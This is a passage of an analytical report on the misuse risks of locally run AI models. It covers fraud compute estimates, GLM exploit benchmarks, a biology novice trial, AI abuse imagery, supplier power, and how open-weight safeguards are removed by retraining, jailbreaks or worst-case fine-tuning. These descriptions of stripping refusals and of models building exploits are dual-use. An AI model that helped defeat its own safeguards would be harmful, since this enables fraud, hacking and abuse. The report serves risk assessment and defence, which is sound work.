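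### Fraud and propaganda on one computer

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, is the most detailed study of whether private users could run harmful campaigns. It covers models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and most of these models fit on a gaming graphics card once quantised.

Puri collected benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's results on six benchmarks into one score out of 100. At each date, Puri took all the models that beat a given score and found the size below which the smallest quarter of them fell. For a score of 35, that size shrank about tenfold in a year. The best model on the leaderboard scored only 52, so 35 was a middling result, and Puri warns that developers may have tuned their models to these tests.

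Puri then estimated how much computing power four kinds of campaign would need, basing each on real events:

| Campaign | Real case | What the models had to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | Theft of over $46 million from the company Ubiquiti in 2015 | 2,500–25,000 emails in 15–30 days |
| Propaganda | 13,000 automated accounts that posted about Brexit | 50,000–100,000 posts in 15–30 days |
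| Phone fraud | Scams using cloned voices | A spoken reply within 1–2 seconds |
| Sexual extortion | DeepNude, a 2019 app that made fake nude pictures | 75,000–150,000 images in 50–100 days |

To calculate the totals, Puri measured how much computing each email, picture or snippet of speech required on a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. The simulation tried many combinations of model size and message length, and Puri widened the resulting range tenfold in each direction. A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could handle much of the range for every campaign. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could handle the top of every range.

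A calculation for a gaming card supports the same conclusion. The largest propaganda campaign in the table comes to 10 million tokens, at 100 tokens per post. An RTX 5090 writing 100 tokens per second could generate that much text in 28 hours, using about $3 of electricity.

Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough to carry out the campaigns. The email simulation also assumes that the fraudster already has access to the company's email accounts, and getting that access is a large part of the crime. The study is therefore strong evidence that a lack of computing power won't stop these campaigns, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed.

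Puri also asked whether governments could block the campaigns by limiting computing power, and concluded that this would disrupt ordinary work. All five legitimate tasks Puri compared needed more computation than any of the campaigns. For example, training a recommendation engine took 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations, and predicting the structures of 559 proteins took 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸.

The comparison looks wrong for the smaller tasks. In Puri's appendix, a day of transcribing calls at a 20-person call centre takes no more than 10¹⁴ operations. But at two operations per parameter per token, even the smallest propaganda campaign (50,000 posts of 50 tokens, written by a model with 2 billion parameters) takes about 10¹⁶. The appendix also lists the product of 1,000 employees, 100 emails and 100 tokens as 800,000 tokens instead of 10 million. Puri's conclusion still holds, because a limit strict enough to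 stop the smallest campaign would also stop the protein research and most evenings of gaming.

### What fraud figures can and cannot show

Puri cites statistics on fraud and phishing that don't separate local AI from cloud AI, and notes that reports of attacks rarely name the model. Americans lost $2.9 billion to business email fraud in 2023, according to the FBI, and the security company SlashNext counted a 1,265% rise in phishing in the year after October 2022. In a survey by McAfee, which sells security software, a quarter of American adults had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had.

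Small models are probably good enough for the parts of fraud that involve writing and imitation. In studies Puri cites, people recognised fake faces made by a model with under a billion parameters only about 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%), and they did about as well with synthetic voices. In another study, Claude 3.5 wrote targeted scam emails as persuasive as those of human experts. Several models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in votes on LM Arena, so Puri expects them to write such emails equally well. That inference is reasonable for a short email, though none of these studies tested it.

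Criminals who wrote their own emails defrauded Ubiquiti seven years before ChatGPT existed. Fraudsters also need a way to reach victims and an account to receive the money, and a language model provides neither. AI might still increase phone fraud substantially, because a cloned voice that can hold a conversation replaces the human caller.

### How well GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 attack software

Hacking depends more on the quality of the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reported results on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code on web pages. The model tries to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can, earning points for each stage from crashing the program to taking it over. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the points, against 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. It also solved 39.3% of a set of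 hacking puzzles, against 65.6% for Mythos Preview.

These scores are lower than the first headlines about GLM-5.2 suggested. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 performed roughly in the same range as Mythos in early tests. Those tests were about finding flaws, while ExploitBench gives the model a flaw and measures what it can do with it. GLM-5.2 was evidently much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

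GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published two weeks after announcing the model, was much better at both. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, reports Anthropic's own tests, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises the results. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 100 tasks involving other free software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored zero.

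CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, published 12 days earlier, sounds less dramatic. According to Vonk, CAISI gave GLM-5.3 61.1% on ExploitBench and the best American model 100%. On a related test, ExploitGym, they scored 9.4% and 44.4%. CAISI gave partial credit and counted the best of three attempts, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April, while CAISI compared it with the best model available. The results are consistent, since CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier, and Mythos Preview was four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

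Attacking a whole network takes more than one working exploit. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

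An Anthropic researcher also tried GLM-5.3 on a real target, a private copy of a popular browser. The model worked for a day with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, and has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but Epoch AI got much the same result using GLM-5.3 on Firefox.

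Both teams knew what to ask for and how to tell whether the attack worked. Beginners may struggle to do the same because models produce many false leads. Noze's article *GLM-5.3* cites the paper behind CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, for which researchers checked 759 crashes by hand and confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws.

### The machines these tests needed

None of these results came from an ordinary home computer. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips, using an 8-bit version whose weights take up about 750 GB. GLM-5.3 is just as large, so most criminals would have to rent a server, which the hosting company could switch off.

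The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash is closer to something people might own. In another of Anthropic's sessions, Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. At Z.ai's prices, the run would have cost $20.40. *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026) estimates that the hardware to run Flash at home costs $5,000 to $15,000. A criminal gang could easily afford that, but most teenagers experimenting with hacking could not.

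One success by an expert who started from a known flaw weakens the idea that needing a server will protect the public for long, though it doesn't show that a novice with Flash could attack any target they chose. If home computers with a gaming card trail the frontier by 8 to 12 months, they would match Mythos Preview on public tests between December 2026 and April 2027. They may take longer to match it in practice, because a real attack is the kind of long task that small models do worst at.

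### No serious attack traced to GLM-5.3

Several prominent people expected a disaster if criminals got a model like Mythos. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it "would be an actual disaster". Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early October that GLM-5.3 tested this prediction. More than a month after Z.ai published the model's weights, he saw "little public evidence that much has changed". He concluded that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends in cybercrime without a sudden jump in risk. Donweb's article *GLM-5.3* makes the narrower claim that, as of 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

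The missing attribution is weaker evidence than it seems, because victims can see that someone has broken in but usually can't tell which model the attacker used. As with propaganda, AI companies' reports leave out misuse of private copies. Saxe cites two cases in which hackers directed teams of AI agents, and the public learned of both from Anthropic.

How much the lack of known cases proves depends on how many attacks one expected. Suppose investigators publicly link one in ten serious AI-assisted attacks to the model used. The chance of hearing of no such link would be 59% after five attacks (0.9⁵), 12% after 20 and 0.5% after 50. Hearing of none would then be good evidence against 50 attacks but hardly any evidence against five. If investigators make the link only once in 50 attacks, the chance of hearing of none is still 36% after 50 attacks. A month is also a short time for criminals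 to learn a new tool and for investigators to finish their work.

Lambert's argument is much stronger against predictions of catastrophe. If hackers had shut down hospitals or power grids across a country, everyone would know, whichever model they had used. That had not happened by the end of October, so the most extreme forecasts look wrong so far.

Lambert became less confident during the month. By 30 October, people were calling a wave of critical flaws in widely used software "Black October". Lambert largely stood by his post but was "nervous about it", and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive period of repairs. He added that an attacker who finds a flaw like the one in Firefox still has to get people to visit the malicious page. On 29 October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, noted that most of the important recent hacks had done no major damage because security testers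 and well-meaning hackers were behind them, and he expected that luck to run out.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that members of Russian-language forums were discussing how to use GLM-5.2 for hacking within about a week of its release. Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon said criminals who used to buy malicious chatbots from each other could now build their own. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said that much of the AI-generated malware researchers had found in real use wasn't very good, and that criminals still lacked the skill to do what they wanted.

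An earlier case shows why reports of AI malware need checking. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, malware that locks up files and demands payment, but it turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. The program relied on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which runs on a gaming computer. It showed that local AI could power malware, but not that criminals were using it that way.

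### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, a good answer from a model is not enough, because someone still has to do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could make up for a lack of experience. They randomly divided 153 novices into two groups, one with help from AI models and the other relying on the internet, and asked both to perform laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of making a virus.

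Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

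This is good evidence that AI did not turn most novices into competent virologists in 2025, but it cannot rule out a smaller effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 5% to 10%, a trial of this size would have missed the difference about three times in four. The trial also did not test people who already had some training, who might gain more. Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year requires only about a 0.3% annual chance of an extra pandemic, and no trial with 153 people could exclude a risk that small.

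The participants used cloud models, but the result now roughly applies to home computers. If home models lag the best cloud models by 8 to 12 months, those that run on a good gaming computer would have matched the best models of mid-2025 on public tests by the summer of 2026. Home models still know fewer facts, which matters in biology, so they may be less helpful than the models in the trial.

No comparable trial exists for the larger open-weight models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this shows only that GLM-5.2 was less likely to refuse.

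### Sexual images of children and adults

The best-documented harm from downloaded models is sexual imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, reported in October 2023 that people had posted 20,254 AI-generated images to one dark-web forum in a single month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and found that 2,978 broke UK law. Some showed real children, including known victims of past abuse. The IWF warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then make as many images as they wanted offline, where no one could detect it. Some governments have since moved to ban tools designed to make such images.

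AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse became more common as the technology improved. The IWF found 13 in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. It placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under UK law.

These figures count only what analysts found, so they leave out anything an offender kept on a private disk. Part of the increase could reflect better detection. The IWF often cannot tell which model made an image, so the figures do not show what share came from home computers. Even with these gaps, the evidence of harm is far stronger than for hacking or biology, because making such an image is itself a crime and analysts can see the result.

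The evidence on adults includes *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), which counted almost 35,000 downloadable models adapted to produce images of particular individuals. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% of the models depicted women, from celebrities to people with a few thousand Instagram followers, and many were openly intended for sexual images. People can make these models on consumer-grade computers. The downloads do not show how many images people made or shared, but they leave little doubt that private users can and do run these models.

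DeepNude shows how hard it is to withdraw such a tool. People downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week in 2019, and copies appeared on other sites after the original closed. Puri says these copies still contribute to sexual extortion, which the FBI called a global crisis in 2023. But the FBI's warning was mainly about criminals who trick children into sending real pictures of themselves and then demand money. That crisis would exist without image models, though the models give these criminals another way to threaten people.

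Closed services have caused the same harm. In January 2026, users of xAI's Grok posted large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some children on the social network X, until the company restricted the feature.

### What a better home model would change

Equally good AI models can have very different effects on different crimes, depending on how much of the work they take over. To use invented percentages, if writing emails is 10% of a fraudster's work, AI that did it all instantly would let the fraudster run at most 11% more frauds (1 ÷ 0.9). If making a convincing fake picture is 95% of an abuser's work, AI that did it instantly would allow up to 20 times as much abuse (1 ÷ 0.05).

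The main obstacle to making fake sexual images of someone was the lack of a good enough model. An abuser needs no contact with the victim and no special materials, and free image generators are now good enough that it takes little skill. Better models will make the pictures and videos more realistic, but withholding those models would not stop abusers from using the generators that are already available.

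Fraudsters and propagandists already have models that write well enough. Their main limits are access to victims' accounts, ways to receive money, and an audience, so banks, email providers and social networks can do more to stop them than restrictions on the next model could. In biology, most people still lack the laboratory skill and materials to cause serious harm. A better model could help with the skill, and would matter most to someone who already had some training and a laboratory.

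The next generation of home models could make the largest difference in hacking. Building a working attack on a modern browser used to take rare expertise, and GLM-5.3 can now do much of that work on a rented server. Attackers still have to choose a target, break in and profit from it, but AI agents are starting to do some of those steps. Once a gaming computer can run a model that capable, many more people will be able to attempt serious attacks without a hosting company that could notice and cut them off.

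## Whether local AI spreads power or concentrates it

Supporters of user-controlled AI say that it moves power from companies and states to individuals. Someone who runs a model at home no longer needs an AI company's ongoing permission, but still relies on the suppliers that trained the model, hosted the file, made the chips and wrote the operating system. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on what these suppliers can take away, compared with what a cloud provider can.

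### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to switch it off three days later. On the evening of 12 June, the company received a US Commerce Department letter that used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

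The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way past Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the technique found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Some observers suspected a political motive. The administration had been in dispute with Anthropic since the company rejected Pentagon contract terms that would have allowed the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

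In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day, with usage capped at half the normal limits for the first week. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) adds that the company also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

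One letter cut off customers around the world within hours, almost none of whom had anything to do with the jailbreak. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn, pointed out that earlier US attempts to restrict software exports, such as encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed. This order worked because the weights had never left Anthropic's control. People outside the United States have a particularly good reason to keep a local model, since the order excluded them for being foreign.

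But a model on a home computer could not have replaced what they lost. Anthropic's customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, which was much better than anything that fits on a gaming graphics card. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 while Fable 5 was offline. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 at agent tasks. However, GLM-5.2 needs a server. A local model would have been far more valuable if the order had covered every American model.

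### What each supplier can take away

| Supplier | Main companies | What they can do to someone who wants a model | What they can do to someone already running one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Google, OpenAI, Mistral | Stop publishing weights | Nothing, though the model goes out of date |
| Chip and memory makers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Apple, TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | Raise prices or serve data centres first | Nothing until the machine breaks |
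| Hosting sites | Hugging Face | Remove the model | Nothing |
| Makers of operating systems and app stores | Apple, Google, Microsoft | Refuse the app that runs it | Restrict the app through an update |

Once people have the model file and a machine to run it, only the maker of the operating system can easily interfere. This makes them more independent than people who use cloud AI. But anyone who wants a newer model or a new computer depends on a few companies at every step.

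Memory is a good example, because it limits which models a device can run. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all the world's main computer memory, and they sell it to both data centres and households. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would close its consumer brand, Crucial, to concentrate on larger customers, because demand for memory from AI data centres was so high.

### Relying on Chinese developers

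Hardly anyone can afford to train a capable model from scratch, so local AI depends on developers who give their models away. In 2026 the best of these developers were mostly Chinese, and Alibaba made several of the strongest models that fit on a gaming card. A Brazilian hospital that runs one is safe from orders like the one in June, but Alibaba and the Chinese government decide whether it gets a better model next year.

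The Chinese and US governments might both reduce the supply of open-weight models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said in July that Beijing was reportedly considering export controls on new open-weight models, while US officials were threatening sanctions against Chinese companies that distilled American models. Developers may also lose interest in releasing their weights. Z.ai's Zixuan Li said in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now" to get people to use the company's models, which suggests that Z.ai could stop publishing them once it has enough foreign customers.

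Uren suspected that the "golden age" of open-weight models was ending. It had not ended by the autumn, since Z.ai and Alibaba published strong new models in August and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash followed. If Chinese developers did stop, people would keep their copies and could keep retraining them, but the best home model would improve much more slowly. In the earlier example, where the frontier gains 15 points a year and home models are a year behind, the gap would triple to 45 points in two years if home models stopped improving. Google, OpenAI and Mistral have also published models that run at home, so the gap would probably grow less than that.

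### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models, for $12.93 billion. The site hosts more than 3 million models and has more than 18 million users. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million. Nvidia presumably wants more than that revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* notes that Nvidia already sells most AI hardware and wants demand for it to grow, and that free models encourage that growth.

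In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer, continue to support rival chips and cloud services, and never require anyone to use Nvidia's chips to build or run a model through it. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) found three commitments in the company's securities filing: to keep the platform open, let people upload and download what they choose, and support other chip makers. The promise never to require Nvidia's chips was not in the filing.

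Nvidia could keep all these promises and still gain a great deal of influence. Jon Peddie Research argues that Nvidia only needs to make the site work exceptionally well with its own cards. If a model runs with one click on an Nvidia card but takes an afternoon to set up on an AMD one, most people will buy Nvidia, even though the site formally supports both.

Nvidia does not own Hugging Face yet. In October, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) said the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. Huang resigned in November, which raised doubts about Nvidia's commitment to open models. In response, Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, reaffirmed his own commitment to them, according to *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de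 Jensen Huang* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026). *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Huang returned to the job on 1 December. On 4 December the deal still needed regulators' approval, and Nvidia expected to complete it in the first half of 2027.

Stan adds that Nvidia is in talks to buy or invest more in Reflection AI, an open-model developer. If both deals went through, one company would make the leading chips, run the main hosting site and control a maker of the models.

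Even so, a model host is one of the easier suppliers to replace. Alibaba runs a similar site called ModelScope, and Mistral distributed early models through BitTorrent, which has people who download a file share pieces of it with others. The difficulty is scale, because a host that serves a 16 GB model to 100,000 people has to send out 1.6 million GB, which few volunteers could pay for alone. Losing Hugging Face would be a nuisance for experts but might stop many beginners. Governments could also exert pressure through the site, whoever owns it. secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026) notes that Nvidia, in its filing, warns investors about government restrictions on open models.

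### Private answers on the vendor's terms

Many people will never download a model because their phone came with one. When an app on an iPhone uses Apple's built-in model to summarise a message, it passes the text to the operating system. The system runs the model, applies Apple's safety checks to the text and the summary, and returns the result. Similarly, apps on Android send requests to a system service called AICore, which holds Google's Gemini Nano model.

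A user's conversations can stay on the phone, but the vendor still controls the model, so Apple or Google could make it refuse to discuss a topic without reading any of them. Vendor-managed AI therefore protects people much better from surveillance than from control.

GZERO Media's *The geopolitics of on-device AI* predicts that device makers, most of them American, will gain influence as AI moves out of data centres. It also describes a possible system in which governments write short instructions on national values and every device loads the ones for its location, much as it sets its time zone. Users could override them. But a government that could make Apple load its instructions might also be able to make Apple remove the override. A phone would then give its owner the government's view of a protest, for example, even though their conversation was private.

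GZERO Media also sees an advantage, because device makers earn money when they sell a phone and so have less reason than cloud companies to keep people chatting. This argument is more convincing for Apple than for Google, which earns most of its money from advertising.

Phone owners can install an app that runs a model of their own choice, but in most countries iPhone owners can get apps only from Apple's store. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, after the Justice Department demanded that it do so. Apple could also remove an app that runs AI models. Laptop and desktop owners can usually install whatever they like. Local AI therefore gives the least independence to people who have only a phone, many of whom live in poorer countries.

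### A higher floor and a longer lead

Cheaper training lets more people reach any given level of AI capability (the access effect), while the biggest spenders use the same savings to move further ahead (the performance effect). Which effect matters more depends on what someone wants to do. A patient who needs a diagnosis explained benefits from a good home model regardless of how good other people's models are. A small investor competing with a bank may do worse even as their own model improves, because the bank's improves more.

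Giving everybody the same model would not remove this advantage, because whoever has more chips can run more copies. In energy tests by Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, one data-centre chip handled 64 requests at once with a model of 8 billion parameters. A company with 1,000 such chips could run 64,000 copies of that model at once, while a family might run a handful.

Better free models still limit what the leaders can do with their advantage, because customers can switch to one that is good enough. This protects people as customers, but it does much less to protect them as competitors or as citizens of a state with its own data centre.

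### Dissidents, police and small states

Open weights most help people who can't train a model themselves or count on access to a closed one. These include the dissident in Gladstein's argument, but also militias and small authoritarian states that American providers would ban. GLM-5.2 runs on eight data-centre chips, which would cost about $200,000 if each were priced like an H100. A police ministry could easily afford that, whereas the machine HRF was testing cost $4,500.

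The home server with two gaming cards described earlier costs $6,000 to $8,000 and can read about 42 million tokens of new text a day, or 420,000 messages of 100 tokens each. An officer who read one message every ten seconds for eight hours would get through 2,880. The server could therefore read as much as 146 officers, although it would make mistakes. Unlike some officers, it would never leak files or refuse an order out of conscience.

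The police still have to obtain the messages, but they can demand them from a phone company. Local AI therefore probably helps the state more with surveillance, even if it helps dissidents more with publishing and organising. It is unclear which effect is larger, and it may vary by country.

### Signs that power is spreading

If local AI were spreading power, a growing share of people would run models they had chosen rather than ones Apple or Google had installed. Surveys could track this better than download counts, which do not show who uses a model or whether anyone does.

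The next shutdown of a major cloud model will be a better test of whether local AI has made hospitals, newsrooms and ministries more independent. It will have done so if they keep working with models on their own machines, but will have made little difference if they switch to another American provider.

Inside the Suits proposes checking, a year after the Hugging Face deal closes, whether people can still upload, download and run models built for AMD or Intel chips on equal terms. This would reveal a broken promise but not the subtler advantage that Jon Peddie Research describes. To detect that advantage, researchers would also need to know whether the share of users running models on other companies' chips was falling.

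Dependence on China is easier to measure. Researchers could estimate how many months separate the best Chinese model that fits on a gaming graphics card from the best one made elsewhere. If the gap is two months, home users could manage without Chinese developers, but if it is two years, they have mostly replaced their earlier dependence with dependence on those developers.

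## Whether safeguards can survive inside a downloaded model

Anyone who holds a model's weights can usually undo its trained refusals, and AISI accepts that no current method guarantees the safety of an open-weight model. Developers can still avoid teaching a model dangerous facts, try to make it resist retraining, or attack the model themselves before release and withhold it if the result is too dangerous. Leaving out dangerous facts has the best evidence, though most of it is from biology.

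### Leaving dangerous facts out of the training data

A model that refuses a question may still contain the answer, so retraining can bring it out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the answer. The researchers, from AISI and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used ordinary text for some models, and for others they removed most documents on biology that could also help make weapons.

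The full filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for words from a list that another AI model had compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these words and were kept. A small classifier then screened the rest. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed words, about 8.4% of the main training set's documents.

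O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. They first had to fix the test, because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers. On a harder version, where the model could not compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They still did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

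That is a very small downside, but these models were weak even by 2025 standards. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 27 times as much text, and the study cannot show whether filtering would have as small a downside in a model that good.

### How much retraining the filter withstood

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on the kind of biology text they had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. That was over ten times as much retraining as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid an alternative safeguard. This matters because people often retrain models at home for innocent reasons.

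Retraining a model for 10,000 steps takes little computing power. At six operations per parameter per token, the whole attack takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 35 hours on a gaming card doing 100 trillion a second. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker could easily run more steps. They think good text to retrain on is scarcer, since the research dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

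But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, warns that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy for ordinary users to download. A safeguard that 99% of users cannot remove may therefore protect nobody once someone in the other 1% shares an altered copy.

Filtering can also hide individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, so an article on farming that briefly mentions a disease would lose only that part. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, small enough for a phone. The largest predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing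 whole documents was much less effective, producing a model that matched an ordinary one trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. The more precise filter slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology but had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as reversing a leading method of "unlearning", which tries to suppress knowledge after training. The filter also worked better as models grew. That trend is a good reason to try the filter on larger models, but it comes only from very small ones.

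### What filtering cannot remove

The main weakness of filtering training data is that a user can supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given a research summary containing each answer. Someone at home could do the same with a web search or a folder of papers.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the information doesn't need the model to repeat it. That is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a plan that draws on dozens of papers. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a filtered model may search badly, as a novice does. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no direct test of this in large models when they wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

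Circuit breaking retrains a model to scramble its internal calculations when a forbidden subject comes up. This did stop models from using the summaries. It also worked when combined with filtering, but every combination failed when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the summaries.

Filtering training data works best on facts that appear in few documents. A model can't deduce from general knowledge which mutation a laboratory happened to observe, so removing the papers that report it keeps the model from learning it. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works less well on bad behaviour because being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no rare knowledge.

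Hacking is harder to filter out of training data than virology because much of it is ordinary programming. Code that teaches a model to repair a flaw also teaches it how the flaw works, and a model that can run programs can test an attack and revise it when it fails. Removing the skill would probably also remove much of what makes the model useful to programmers. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem.

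### Training a model to resist retraining

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a safeguard so hard to remove that an attacker would be better off training a new model from scratch. In one version, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model, then adjusts the weights so that the same retraining does less to remove the safeguard. The model must also stay good at everything else, and legitimate users must still be able to adapt it.

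Methods for making a downloaded model's safeguards resist retraining have not worked well so far. Casper and colleagues found that inventors of these methods often report resistance to retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that the best methods last only several hundred retraining steps when outsiders test them. The results differ partly because a defence can stop the attack its inventors prepared for but fail against a slightly different one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Casper and colleagues' finding in calling for better methods.

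*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences, against the same set of attacks. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test, because a model that will answer anything is of little use to a criminal if it is no longer capable. Every model failed, although one defence reduced the harm somewhat. The model with that defence scored only about 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. Seven defences that the researchers applied themselves did no better overall.

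Most of these models had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so the result applies directly to phones and home computers. Models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were just as vulnerable in smaller checks. But Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that make a model refuse, so their results do not contradict the evidence that filtering works.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

Since no safeguard is certain to last, a developer can estimate how dangerous a model would be without any. OpenAI did this before releasing its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests and to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and used OpenAI's own best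 training methods.

The threshold was the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy. A model reaches this level in biology if it can give novices enough real help to create a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's closed model o3 for comparison because OpenAI had already judged it to be below this level.

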